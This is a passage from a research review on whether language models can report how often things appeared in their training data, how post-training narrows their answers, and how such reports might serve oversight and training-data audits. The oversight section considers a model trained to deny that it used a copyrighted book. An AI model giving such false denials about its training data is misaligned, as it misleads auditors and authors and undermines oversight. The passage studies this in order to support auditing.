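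**A second model could estimate the first one's counts.** Researchers would fine-tune two models of similar ability on the same sample of true counts from the first model's corpus, then test both on new names. They would repeat this with counts from the second model's corpus, in case the first model is simply better at estimating frequencies. If each model did better on its own corpus, that would be evidence of privileged access. *Would this change your answer?* used the same design for behaviour, but no one appears to have tried it for frequency.

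This design avoids much of the similarity problem because the correct answer is a count in a corpus. When a model predicts its own behaviour, the correct answer is something it produces, so it has the advantage of resembling itself. Fine-tuning could also teach each model to report a trace that it could not report before, as the training-order experiment did for recency. Researchers would therefore also need to test the models before fine-tuning, with several differently worded questions, to find out whether they could already report it.

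## How post-training changes a model's frequency estimates

Post-training teaches a model to give good answers, which is a different goal from preserving the frequencies it learned in pretraining.

Post-training can change how varied a model's answers are. If asked a hundred times to name a US state, a base model might name thirty different states, while its tuned version might say "California" nearly every time. Post-training can also change the model's internal probabilities, including those it assigns to text it reads, such as a sentence about Vermont. Finally, it can change what the model says when asked for the whole distribution of states, for example "California 12%, Texas 9%".

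For one-word answers at the standard sampling setting, the spread of a model's answers directly reflects its probabilities for that question. But those probabilities can collapse onto one answer even while the model still states a reasonable distribution.

### The same answer again and again

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of requests. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of requests, and it answered heads in 85% of simulated coin flips. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of requests. Five other instruction-tuned models also each favoured one number (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1).

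The researchers then told GPT-4o which distribution to follow. When they asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 requests, a total-variation distance of 0.30 from the target. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. The model therefore used the instruction only to pick the more likely option.

The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, can't be set high enough to fix this. The model's score for A, before conversion to a probability, was 14.75 higher than its score for B, which makes A about 2.5 million times as probable. A 70/30 split requires a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Temperature divides the gap, so a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

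Step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. In one version, the model had to generate a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. Its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

### How the narrowing builds up

To see whether post-training was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions on five target distributions. The average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5, although tuning improved Llama's 70/30 split. The base models were also poor samplers, and all three failed on the two uneven five-way targets.

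OLMo 2 shows how the error accumulates because its developers released a version after each stage. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Training on example answers accounts for about 41% of the increase, training on preferences for 44% and reinforcement learning for 15%. Each stage built on the one before, so these shares don't show what any stage would do alone.

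Further training does not always make a model's estimates worse. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 and was pretrained further on trillions of tokens, mostly code. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

The comparison between base and tuned models had a weakness because the base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models received none. Jang and colleagues removed this difference with a weight-interpolation test, in which they kept the prompt the same and scaled the update that post-training had made to every parameter of the base model. If a parameter is 2.0 in the base model and 2.4 in the tuned one, half the update gives 2.2 and 1.25 times the update gives 2.5. For OLMo 2, the update covered only the first stage of post-training.

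| Share of update applied | OLMo 2: distance from target | OLMo 2: probability of top answer | Qwen2.5: distance from target | Qwen2.5: probability of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

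The error grows with the size of the update, which is good evidence that the change in the parameters causes it. But the two models' errors differ. A model that matched the five targets perfectly would give its top answer an average probability of (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.46. With the full update, Qwen2.5's average is much higher, at 0.849. OLMo 2's is close to correct, at 0.477, yet its distance from the targets grew by a third. It must have favoured some wrong options, or been too certain on some targets and too uncertain on others. Post-training therefore does more to these probabilities than concentrate them on one answer.

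### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues argue that the model still has the knowledge after the collapse. GPT-4o's average distance from the five targets was 0.03 when it wrote out 20 sample answers at once or stated the probabilities, compared with 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time.

This result is weak evidence that the model retains anything it learned about frequencies in pretraining, because the prompt states the target distribution. A model that has just read "70% A and 30% B" can describe the distribution by repeating those numbers. The result does show that the model can still read and use numbers given in the prompt.

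Their survey experiment is stronger evidence because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. It used 100 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, each with a five-point scale. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 imaginary people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated in a single response what share of the public would choose each option. The distance from the real results was 0.46 for the imaginary people and 0.22 for the direct estimates. Three open models showed the same pattern, with distances of 0.44 to 0.53 for the imaginary people and 0.24 to 0.29 for the direct estimates. Basing the imaginary people on actual respondents did not help.

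Some of this advantage could come from spreading the answers out, which takes no knowledge of public opinion. Suppose the true shares are 10%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 15%. A model that always picks the most popular option has a distance of 0.70, while a guess of 20% for every option has a distance of 0.15. Jang and colleagues similarly note that almost any added spread reduces the error relative to a collapsed baseline. They make this point about another of their methods, which varies the wording of the question and the order of the options and lowers the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. The stated shares would be better evidence of knowledge if they were also closer to the true shares than an even split is.

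The survey also measures people's opinions rather than how often things appear in the training data. Pew publishes its results, so a model could have read some of them and used general knowledge of American politics to help estimate the rest. GPT-4o's base model is not public, so the experiment cannot show whether post-training changed the shares GPT-4o states.

### Why raters' preferences could narrow the answers

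Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing partly to the people whose preferences guide post-training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar, predictable text. If raters favour such text even when it is no better, training on their preferences will make the model favour it too. The paper calls this typicality bias and writes the reward for an answer y as

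reward(y) = usefulness(y) + α × log P_base(y),

where P_base(y) is the probability that the base model gives the answer. If α is above zero, raters reward an answer for being probable as well as for being useful.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more probable answer received a higher helpfulness rating. They found values of 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used, both clearly above zero. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often easy to predict, so the apparent preference for typical text may partly be a preference for clear text.

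Preference training usually also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength β. For answers that are equally useful, the best solution under both pressures is

P_tuned(y) ∝ P_base(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model gives California a probability of 0.5, Texas 0.3 and Vermont 0.2, and γ is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most common answer gains probability and the others lose it, but the order stays the same. If post-training did nothing else, anyone who could see the tuned model's probabilities could still rank the states correctly, and could recover the base model's probabilities by working out γ.

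In practice, tuning can change the order of the probabilities. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculated the exact probabilities that 15 base models and their tuned versions gave to each number when choosing from 30. In one pair, the base model gave its highest probability, 0.178, to 17, while the tuned model gave 0.993 to 15 and almost none to 17. Raising probabilities to a power cannot reorder them in this way. The paper concludes that tuning concentrates probability on one number, which varies by model and which the base model does not predict.

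Typicality bias in preference data also cannot explain the first part of the increase in OLMo 2, which came before any training on preferences. Nor does it explain the result for the tuned Mistral model, which had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to its public description.

### Stated probabilities compared with web text

Zhang and colleagues propose getting around the collapse with verbalized sampling, where the prompt asks for several answers together with their probabilities. A collapsed model still gives its most probable response, but that response is now a distribution over answers, which might resemble the one learned in pretraining.

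*Verbalized Sampling* includes one of the closest available tests of stated frequencies, using the names of US states. It compares the models' answers with how often the states appear in RedPajama, an open corpus of about 900 million web documents. The paper reports the mismatch as KL divergence, where lower means a closer match.

| Model | One state at a time | A list of states | States with probabilities |
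|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.542 | 0.438 | 0.139 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.759 | 0.438 | 0.150 |

The lists named every state equally often, so 0.438 is the score for an even split. The stated probabilities did much better, so they contained information about which states people write about most. Repeated sampling would have revealed far less. In another test in the same paper, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "California" 95 times out of 100 and named only one other state, leaving 48 states tied at zero.

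Here too, a model could do well from general knowledge alone, by giving each state's share of the population. Comparing those shares with the states' shares of mentions in RedPajama would show how much of the model's accuracy this explains. Names with more than one meaning would be especially informative, because a model that relied on population would underestimate how often they appear. A simple count of "Washington" includes the capital city and the first president, and a count of "Georgia" includes the country.

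RedPajama is also only a stand-in for the two companies' private training data, and the prompt asked for the probabilities of different responses without mentioning a corpus. The paper calls the experiment a proof of concept on a toy task.

The probabilities matter less if the goal is only to get varied answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. With up to 1,000 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.2% of the possible answers when it gave probabilities and 94.1% when it did not. The test did not check whether the probabilities were accurate.

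Verbalized sampling also recovers only part of the diversity that post-training removes. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the output's diversity score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it was about 15%.

### Fine-tuning that widens the answers

Further training does not have to narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures spread by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For a 70/30 split, this chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model's answers are too narrow if they match more often than this and too varied if they match less often.

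Training on a limited sample can make a model's answers either too narrow or too varied. Suppose the true split is 70/30, so two random answers match with probability 0.58. If one training run produces a 90/10 split and another produces 50/50, the average split is exactly right, but the match probabilities are 0.82 and 0.50, which average 0.66. Random variation between runs therefore makes models too narrow on average. Now suppose a model starts at 50/50 and is trained on too little data to change that. Its match probability stays at 0.50, so it is too varied. The overall result depends on which effect is larger.

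With enough data from the target population, both errors shrink. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on real survey responses. Before this training, for three of the four models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two survey respondents. Afterwards, the ratio was close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models started above the human level and others below it, and they moved towards it.

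The right spread doesn't guarantee the right answers, because two answers are as likely to match under a 30/70 split as under a 70/30 split. The results show that a tuned model can regain a realistic spread if its training examples have one. Ordinary post-training usually lacks such examples because it is meant to teach the model to give a good answer to each request. Skobelev and colleagues also note that collecting more preference data doesn't remove the narrowing that preference training causes.

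In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) train models directly to follow a stated distribution. Before this training, their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could usually state such distributions correctly, but when told that a coin lands on heads 0.5% of the time, it gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%.

Standard reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, but a single "heads" is neither right nor wrong. Arabi and colleagues therefore generate a group of answers and score each one by

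2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers in the group).

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 11 answers has ten As and one B. For each A, nine of the other ten answers are also A, so it scores 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. The single B scores 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training then makes B more likely. After training, the probability of heads for the biased coin fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is a large improvement but still eight times the target.

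This method trains a model to sample from a distribution that someone has specified. If the model's stated figure for a name is 10% of mentions but the true figure is 1%, training it to sample at the stated rate would only reproduce the error. Improving the stated figure would require training on true counts.

### Overused phrases and blurred genres

Post-training also changes how often words appear in a model's ordinary writing. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 13 models the first 500 words of each of 500 texts from a corpus of modern British English and had them continue. "Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the models' combined output and 7 times per million in the human corpus. "A testament to the" occurs 163 times per million in the models' output and never in the human corpus, which has only about a million words.

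The excess comes mainly from instruction-tuned models, including models from different companies, while the phrase is rare or absent in the output of base models. Milička and colleagues suggest that developers often tune models on text written by other models, which would let such phrases spread. The human corpus isn't the training data of any of these models, so 7 per million is not the phrase's training frequency. But the base models' low rates suggest that the phrase was not especially common in their training data. An estimate of its frequency in English based on the combined output would be about 32 times too high.

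In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for single words. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. But the tuned models used some obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did.

Llama 3's base models stayed much closer to human rates, and their largest errors look more like chance. The smaller model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one text repeated the name 308 times. More samples would average out that kind of error, but not the bias towards "tapestry", which appears throughout the output.

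Tuning also makes a model's writing more alike across genres. Reinhart and colleagues note that words such as "palpable" are normal in fiction but stand out in a news report or an academic article. The tuned models also used a dense, noun-heavy style even when prompted to match informal speech. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found that in English, a base version of Llama 3.1 matched the style of human genres best overall. One tuned model wrote some very different texts in nearly the same style. Methods that estimate the mix of genres in training data from a model's output therefore need separate testing on tuned models.

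A model could overuse a phrase such as "a testament to the" and still correctly report that it is rare in human writing. These studies didn't test the models' frequency reports, so they don't show whether the bias carries over to those reports. GPT-4o-mini's very low familiarity ratings for taboo German words suggest that the bias might sometimes carry over.

### Calibration before and after post-training

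A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Post-training clearly made calibration worse on the target distributions in Jang and colleagues' tests. But the model had to produce random answers in those tests, which is different from being confident about a fact.

White and Arase found a related effect when they tested models on grammar. Instruction tuning consistently made the models' log probabilities less reliable for identifying which of two sentences was grammatical, and those probabilities also agreed less with the models' stated judgments. A model's answers can therefore stay accurate even as its probabilities become less informative. The same could happen with frequency. If so, asking a tuned model might work better than measuring its log probabilities, while measuring them might work better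 for its base model.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests what models know about distributions in real-world populations, comes closest to directly comparing this knowledge before and after tuning. In all five pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned version did as well or better overall, although tuning lowered scores on some tasks in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families. Some of the improvement may come from tuned models following the instructions in a question better, but the result is still evidence that post-training doesn't generally destroy this kind of knowledge.

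None of these studies compares the frequencies stated by base and tuned models with true counts from their training data, and perhaps no published study does. The Olmo 3 popularity judgments came only from instruction-tuned models. OLMo 2 would suit such a test because its corpus is open. Researchers could give the model from each training stage the same worked examples, ask which of two names is more common in text, and compare its answers and the names' log probabilities with the counts. If the answers improved from stage to stage while the log probabilities became less informative, post-training would be helping the model report what it had learned. If both became worse, post-training would be making the information harder to recover from either the answers or the log probabilities.

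## What frequency reports could add to oversight

Suppose a model could say roughly how common something was in its training text. The case for relying on such statements to oversee a model needs four premises:

1. How often an item appeared in training affects the model's behaviour on that item.
2. The model can report how often the item appeared.
3. The report gives overseers information that they could not get more reliably in another way.
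4. The report stays truthful when the answer is unwelcome, for example to the company that built the model.

It is well established that how often something appears in training data affects a model's behaviour, at least when it recalls facts. Models' reports are accurate enough to rank many words and well-known names by frequency, but there is little evidence that they are more precise than that. Whether this is accurate enough depends on how the reports are used, as does whether the other two premises hold.

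### Knowing when to doubt an answer

Models recall rare facts less reliably, so a model that recognised a topic as rare could decline to answer or look the answer up first. A rough estimate would be enough for this, and one based on general knowledge of how famous the topic is might work just as well as one based on a trace of training.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested whether popularity helps predict which of a model's answers are right. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all now old. The models named the director of a film, the performer of a song or the birthplace of a basketball player. The researchers counted how many language editions of Wikipedia cover each entity, and how many Wikipedia documents mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. They also asked the models to estimate these quantities.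 They then trained a small neural network to predict whether each answer was right from the popularity figures and the probability the model assigned to its answer.

The table shows the percentage of answers that each method correctly classified as right or wrong, averaged over the six models.

| Signal | Films | Songs | Birthplaces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated confidence | 65.0 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 62.9 |
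| Agreement between repeated answers | 79.3 | 83.5 | 67.2 | 76.7 |
| Answer probability | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 | 77.1 |
| Answer probability and model's own popularity estimates | 83.5 | 83.6 | 70.0 | 79.0 |
| Answer probability and outside popularity counts | 91.4 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 83.7 |

The models' own estimates raised the average by 1.9 points, less than a third of the 6.6-point gain from the outside counts, which are public data. The network itself made no difference, since the average stayed at 77.1% when it received only the answer probability. For names alone, an overseer could also use Wikipedia pageviews, which Abdallah and colleagues found are fairly closely related to models' log probabilities.

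Asking the models directly whether they could answer worked much worse than any other method in the table. But Ni and colleagues tested this stated confidence on its own, and tested the models' popularity estimates only in combination with answer probability, so the results don't show that asking about popularity is better than asking about confidence. A fair comparison would combine each with answer probability.

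The most useful count was how often the subject and the answer appeared together. Used alone, it classified 79.0% of answers correctly, compared with 64.5% for the subject's popularity. But there is less evidence that models can report this kind of frequency than any other. Adding the models' own estimates of co-occurrence to answer probability gained only 1.1 points, while adding the true Wikipedia counts gained 5.5.

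A check for rare answers would also miss errors in which a model replaces an obscure answer with a famous one. When GPT-3.5 Turbo got a birthplace wrong, the city it named typically had articles in 186 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 75 for the true birthplace. For films and songs, the models were generally more confident in wrong answers that often appeared alongside the subject. Checking whether the subject is rare might catch some of these errors.

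In stronger models, rarity may predict missing facts better than false ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) grouped 600 entities into three popularity levels by their number of Wikidata statements. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of reference facts it supplied, rose from 24% for the least popular entities to 39% for the most popular. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, rose only from 76% to 79%. Omitting its statements about the least popular entities would therefore have removed about three correct statements for every false one. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose more, from 51% to 63%.

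This may be because GPT-5.4 already leaves out much of what it is unsure about. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes that models' internal confidence drives whether they abstain, even after accounting for question difficulty. A frequency report would then be useful only if it added information beyond the confidence signal the model already uses.

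A system with access to the training corpus can search it for the answer instead of estimating how common the answer is. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) presents such a system for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The system retrieves the ten passages closest to the question from the model's own pretraining data, and a trained classifier checks whether any of them contains the answer. If none does, the system replies "I don't know".

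On trivia questions, the system scored 58.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 40.1 for the best method that relied on the model's memory. Most of this gain must come from better answers rather than better refusals, because only 594 of the 11,266 test questions had no supporting document in the corpus. But the system also refused 88% of questions in a separate set that even people cannot answer. The model's output probabilities were nearly the same for trivia questions with and without a supporting document, so the search added information that was missing from those probabilities.

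Asking a model how popular a topic is might still help a user who sees only the model's text. This takes one extra request, whereas Ni and colleagues generated ten extra answers per question from most models to measure agreement. The user could then search only when the topic seemed rare.

### Finding out what a closed model trained on

An author may want to know whether a company used a book without permission. A researcher may want to know whether a model was trained on questions from a test later used to measure its ability, a problem called benchmark contamination. In both cases, the most important question is whether the count is zero. General knowledge is not enough to answer it, because knowing that a book is famous does not show that a particular company used it.

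Models' yes-or-no answers about whether individual books were in their training data have been unreliable. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a recognition test instead. A second model writes three paraphrases of a passage, and the model being tested must pick the original. The test repeats the question with the four options in all 24 orders, because models tend to favour certain positions, and averages the results over about 34 passages per book. Because a model may favour an author's own wording even in a book it hasn't seen, the test compares these results with those for books published after the model's training ended.

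For older books, ChatGPT picked the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 picked it 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Across five models with accessible probabilities, the method separated older books from new ones with an average AUC of 0.92. Ten people who took the same test were right 34% of the time and did slightly better on the new books, so the older originals were not obviously easier to spot.

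However, many of the older books were bestsellers. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that quotations and discussions online could have made the passages familiar to a model that was not trained on the book itself. The difference in dates is also a concern, because *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple classifiers could separate training texts from other texts in common membership inference test sets without using the model. Comparing each passage with its own paraphrases reduces this problem but does not guarantee that old and new originals are equally easy to recognise.

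Later tests of DE-COP were less encouraging. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to 600 single passages with GPT-3.5, where DE-COP scored only 58 to 63 out of 100 on three measures. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tested it on paywalled text from technical books published by O'Reilly Media, which one of the researchers runs. For GPT-4o, the AUC was 0.82 for whole books and 0.64 for single paragraphs.

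The apparently strong result for whole books is uncertain because it compares 19 older books with only five newer ones, and its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Rosenblat and colleagues later found that draft chapters of two of the five "unseen" books had been available before the cutoff. Including those books probably made the test look weaker than it was, since the AUC for all text rose from 0.79 to 0.86 when they removed one of them. The discovery also shows how hard it is to find text that a closed model has certainly never seen.

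The test may also become less useful as models improve. On books published after the cutoff, GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the original 31% of the time, GPT-4o mini 57% and GPT-4o 78%. More capable models can apparently recognise human writing among machine-written paraphrases without having trained on the text. As the rate for unseen books approaches 100%, prior exposure can raise it less.

Other signs of exposure have similar problems with individual texts. Nik Khah found that loss barely reflects how many copies of a text were in the training data when there were fewer than about a thousand. Liu and colleagues showed that a model can complete a passage even when its training data contained only near-copies of it.

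Benchmark audits often fail, even though they can combine evidence from many questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models, and 201 of 335 results were correct. One method shows the model an example from a dataset and checks whether this helps it predict another. It may not help if the model has already trained on that dataset. In one test, this method flagged all 32 combinations of model and text as training data, although half of the texts came from held-out data.

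An audit that finds nothing can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the audit is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of questions that an auditor needs:

n ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model trained on. The strength of the signal, e, is the difference in average score between seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. The constant gives an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate.

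The formula also applies to stated answers. Suppose a model says it has seen 30% of the questions it trained on and 20% of the others. The standard deviation among unseen questions is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so e is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If the model trained on the whole benchmark, an auditor could detect this with about 100 questions. If it trained on a tenth, the auditor would need about 9,900, more than many benchmarks contain. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable when it called for small samples. To measure e, the auditor also needs some questions that the model has certainly seen and others that it has not.

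A company facing a copyright claim over a book would prefer its model to tell auditors that it was not trained on the book, and post-training could teach the model to do so. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the company trains the model to say that it has no information about its training data.

Such trained answers can depend heavily on the format of the question. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) studied models' statements about themselves, mainly about consciousness. Without the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, most of the trained self-description disappeared and the models behaved much more like base models.

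However, removing a trained denial might not reveal an accurate answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour. The descriptions were stable, with reliability scores of 0.8 to 0.95, but they fitted other models about as well as the model that gave them. Prompts designed to reduce suppression did not restore self-knowledge. An auditor who repeatedly gets the same answer about how common a book is in the training data therefore has little reason to trust it more.

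A classifier trained on a model's internal activations might detect a false denial about its training data. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) uses such classifiers to estimate what a model internally treats as true, including on questions where training probably encourages it to deny knowledge. However, outside auditors usually cannot see a closed model's activations.

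### Explaining a behaviour by what was common

If a model keeps repeating a false claim or expresses hostility towards a group, an overseer may want to know whether that claim or attitude was common in its training data. The answer could affect the remedy, because filtering the pretraining corpus makes sense if the problem started there, but not if it came from a small set of post-training examples.

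A ranking would be enough for some of these questions. If a model keeps asserting a claim that was denied more often than asserted in its corpus, frequency alone doesn't explain the behaviour, and the overseer can look for another cause. But if the claim was asserted more often, the ranking would not show whether assertions made up 51% or 99% of the statements on the subject. A model that had learned those proportions would behave very differently in the two cases. Questions about genres often require shares as well, since knowing that code ranks third doesn't show whether it makes up 2% or 20% of the corpus.

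An accurate report about pretraining data could still mislead readers about which stage of training produced a behaviour. To explain models' statements about themselves, *Who Put the I in AI?* counted relevant phrases in two pretraining corpora and two collections of post-training data. It also tracked the models' behaviour across 66 pretraining snapshots and three stages of post-training. Much of the behaviour depended on the assistant format, so pretraining counts alone would not have fully explained it.

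Reports about offensive material may be especially unreliable. GPT-4o-mini's familiarity ratings for taboo German words were far too low. If the same bias affected reports about hateful claims, a model would understate how common those claims were in its training text, and an overseer might wrongly rule out that text as a cause.

### What a factor of ten allows

For names that served as answers, Merullo and colleagues' estimates from open weights were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Suppose a model's own reports were always that accurate.

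Suppose a user asks a question, and the model reports that the fact needed to answer it appeared 30 times in training, which puts the true number between 3 and 300. On the learning curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their most efficient model, the chance of recalling the fact correctly is about 26% after 3 occurrences and 56% after 300. Looking the fact up makes sense in either case, so the estimate is accurate enough for deciding whether to do so.

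Suppose an auditor asks how often a benchmark question appeared in the training data, and the model's answer is "about once". One copy or ten would mean that the benchmark is contaminated, and zero would mean that it is clean. A guarantee of accuracy within a factor of ten cannot distinguish these cases, because no factor turns zero into one. The auditor would need a different measure of accuracy, namely how often the model outputs "about once" when the true count is zero.

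A model's estimates can reliably show which of two claims is more common only if the true counts are far apart. If the corpus contains 6,000 assertions of a claim and 1,000 denials, a model whose estimates can be off by a factor of 10 could report 600 assertions and 10,000 denials, which reverses the order. Because the two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions, the order is certain to be right only if the true counts differ by more than a factor of 100. Asking the model to compare the claims directly might work better if it tends to overestimate or underestimate both.

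### Direct routes to the same information

When a corpus is open, searching it is usually better than asking the model. For *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) needed historical documents that a model had not seen. They found no reliable detection method that worked for any model, so they used OLMo 2 and searched its training data for every sentence in 20,686 documents. They excluded the 4,499 documents with at least 100 matches. These averaged about 6,700 tokens, compared with about 1,900 for the others, so the rule may have excluded some long documents just because they contained many stock sentences.

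Sui and colleagues also had OLMo 2 continue documents from each group. The continuations' average similarity to the real text was 0.30 for the documents with many matches and 0.28 for the others. This difference was consistent with the search results, but too small to be much use for classifying individual documents.

Aliases complicate searches for names, but *LMEnt* (2025) provides tools that find the pretraining passages mentioning a particular entity. In a test on 60 entities, 91% to 99% of the passages they found were correct, depending on the settings and the number of passages.

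A random sample is often enough to estimate the frequency of common genres or attitudes. If 7% of the documents in a corpus are code, a sample of 10,000 will usually give an estimate between 6.5% and 7.5%. Another language model could classify the documents, although its mistakes would add to the error. Sampling works poorly for rare claims, which may not appear in the sample at all.

Output-tracing tools start from a model's answer. OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute's tool for its OLMo models, finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. This can suggest where a strange statement came from, but a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer. The model could also have learned the claim from paraphrases the tool doesn't find.

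The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, both closed and open-source, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026.

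In its July 2025 template, the Commission asks providers to list their main public datasets and describe other sources, such as licensed data, user data and text from other models. Most providers must also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of scraped content, while smaller companies can list fewer.

These summaries can show that a provider collected text from a publisher's website, but they do not have to list individual works or include how often anything appeared, so they cannot settle whether a model trained on a particular paywalled book or test question. A truthful report from the model would be most valuable for such questions, but outsiders have no counts to check it against. A regulator with access to the corpus could check the report, but could also search for the book directly.
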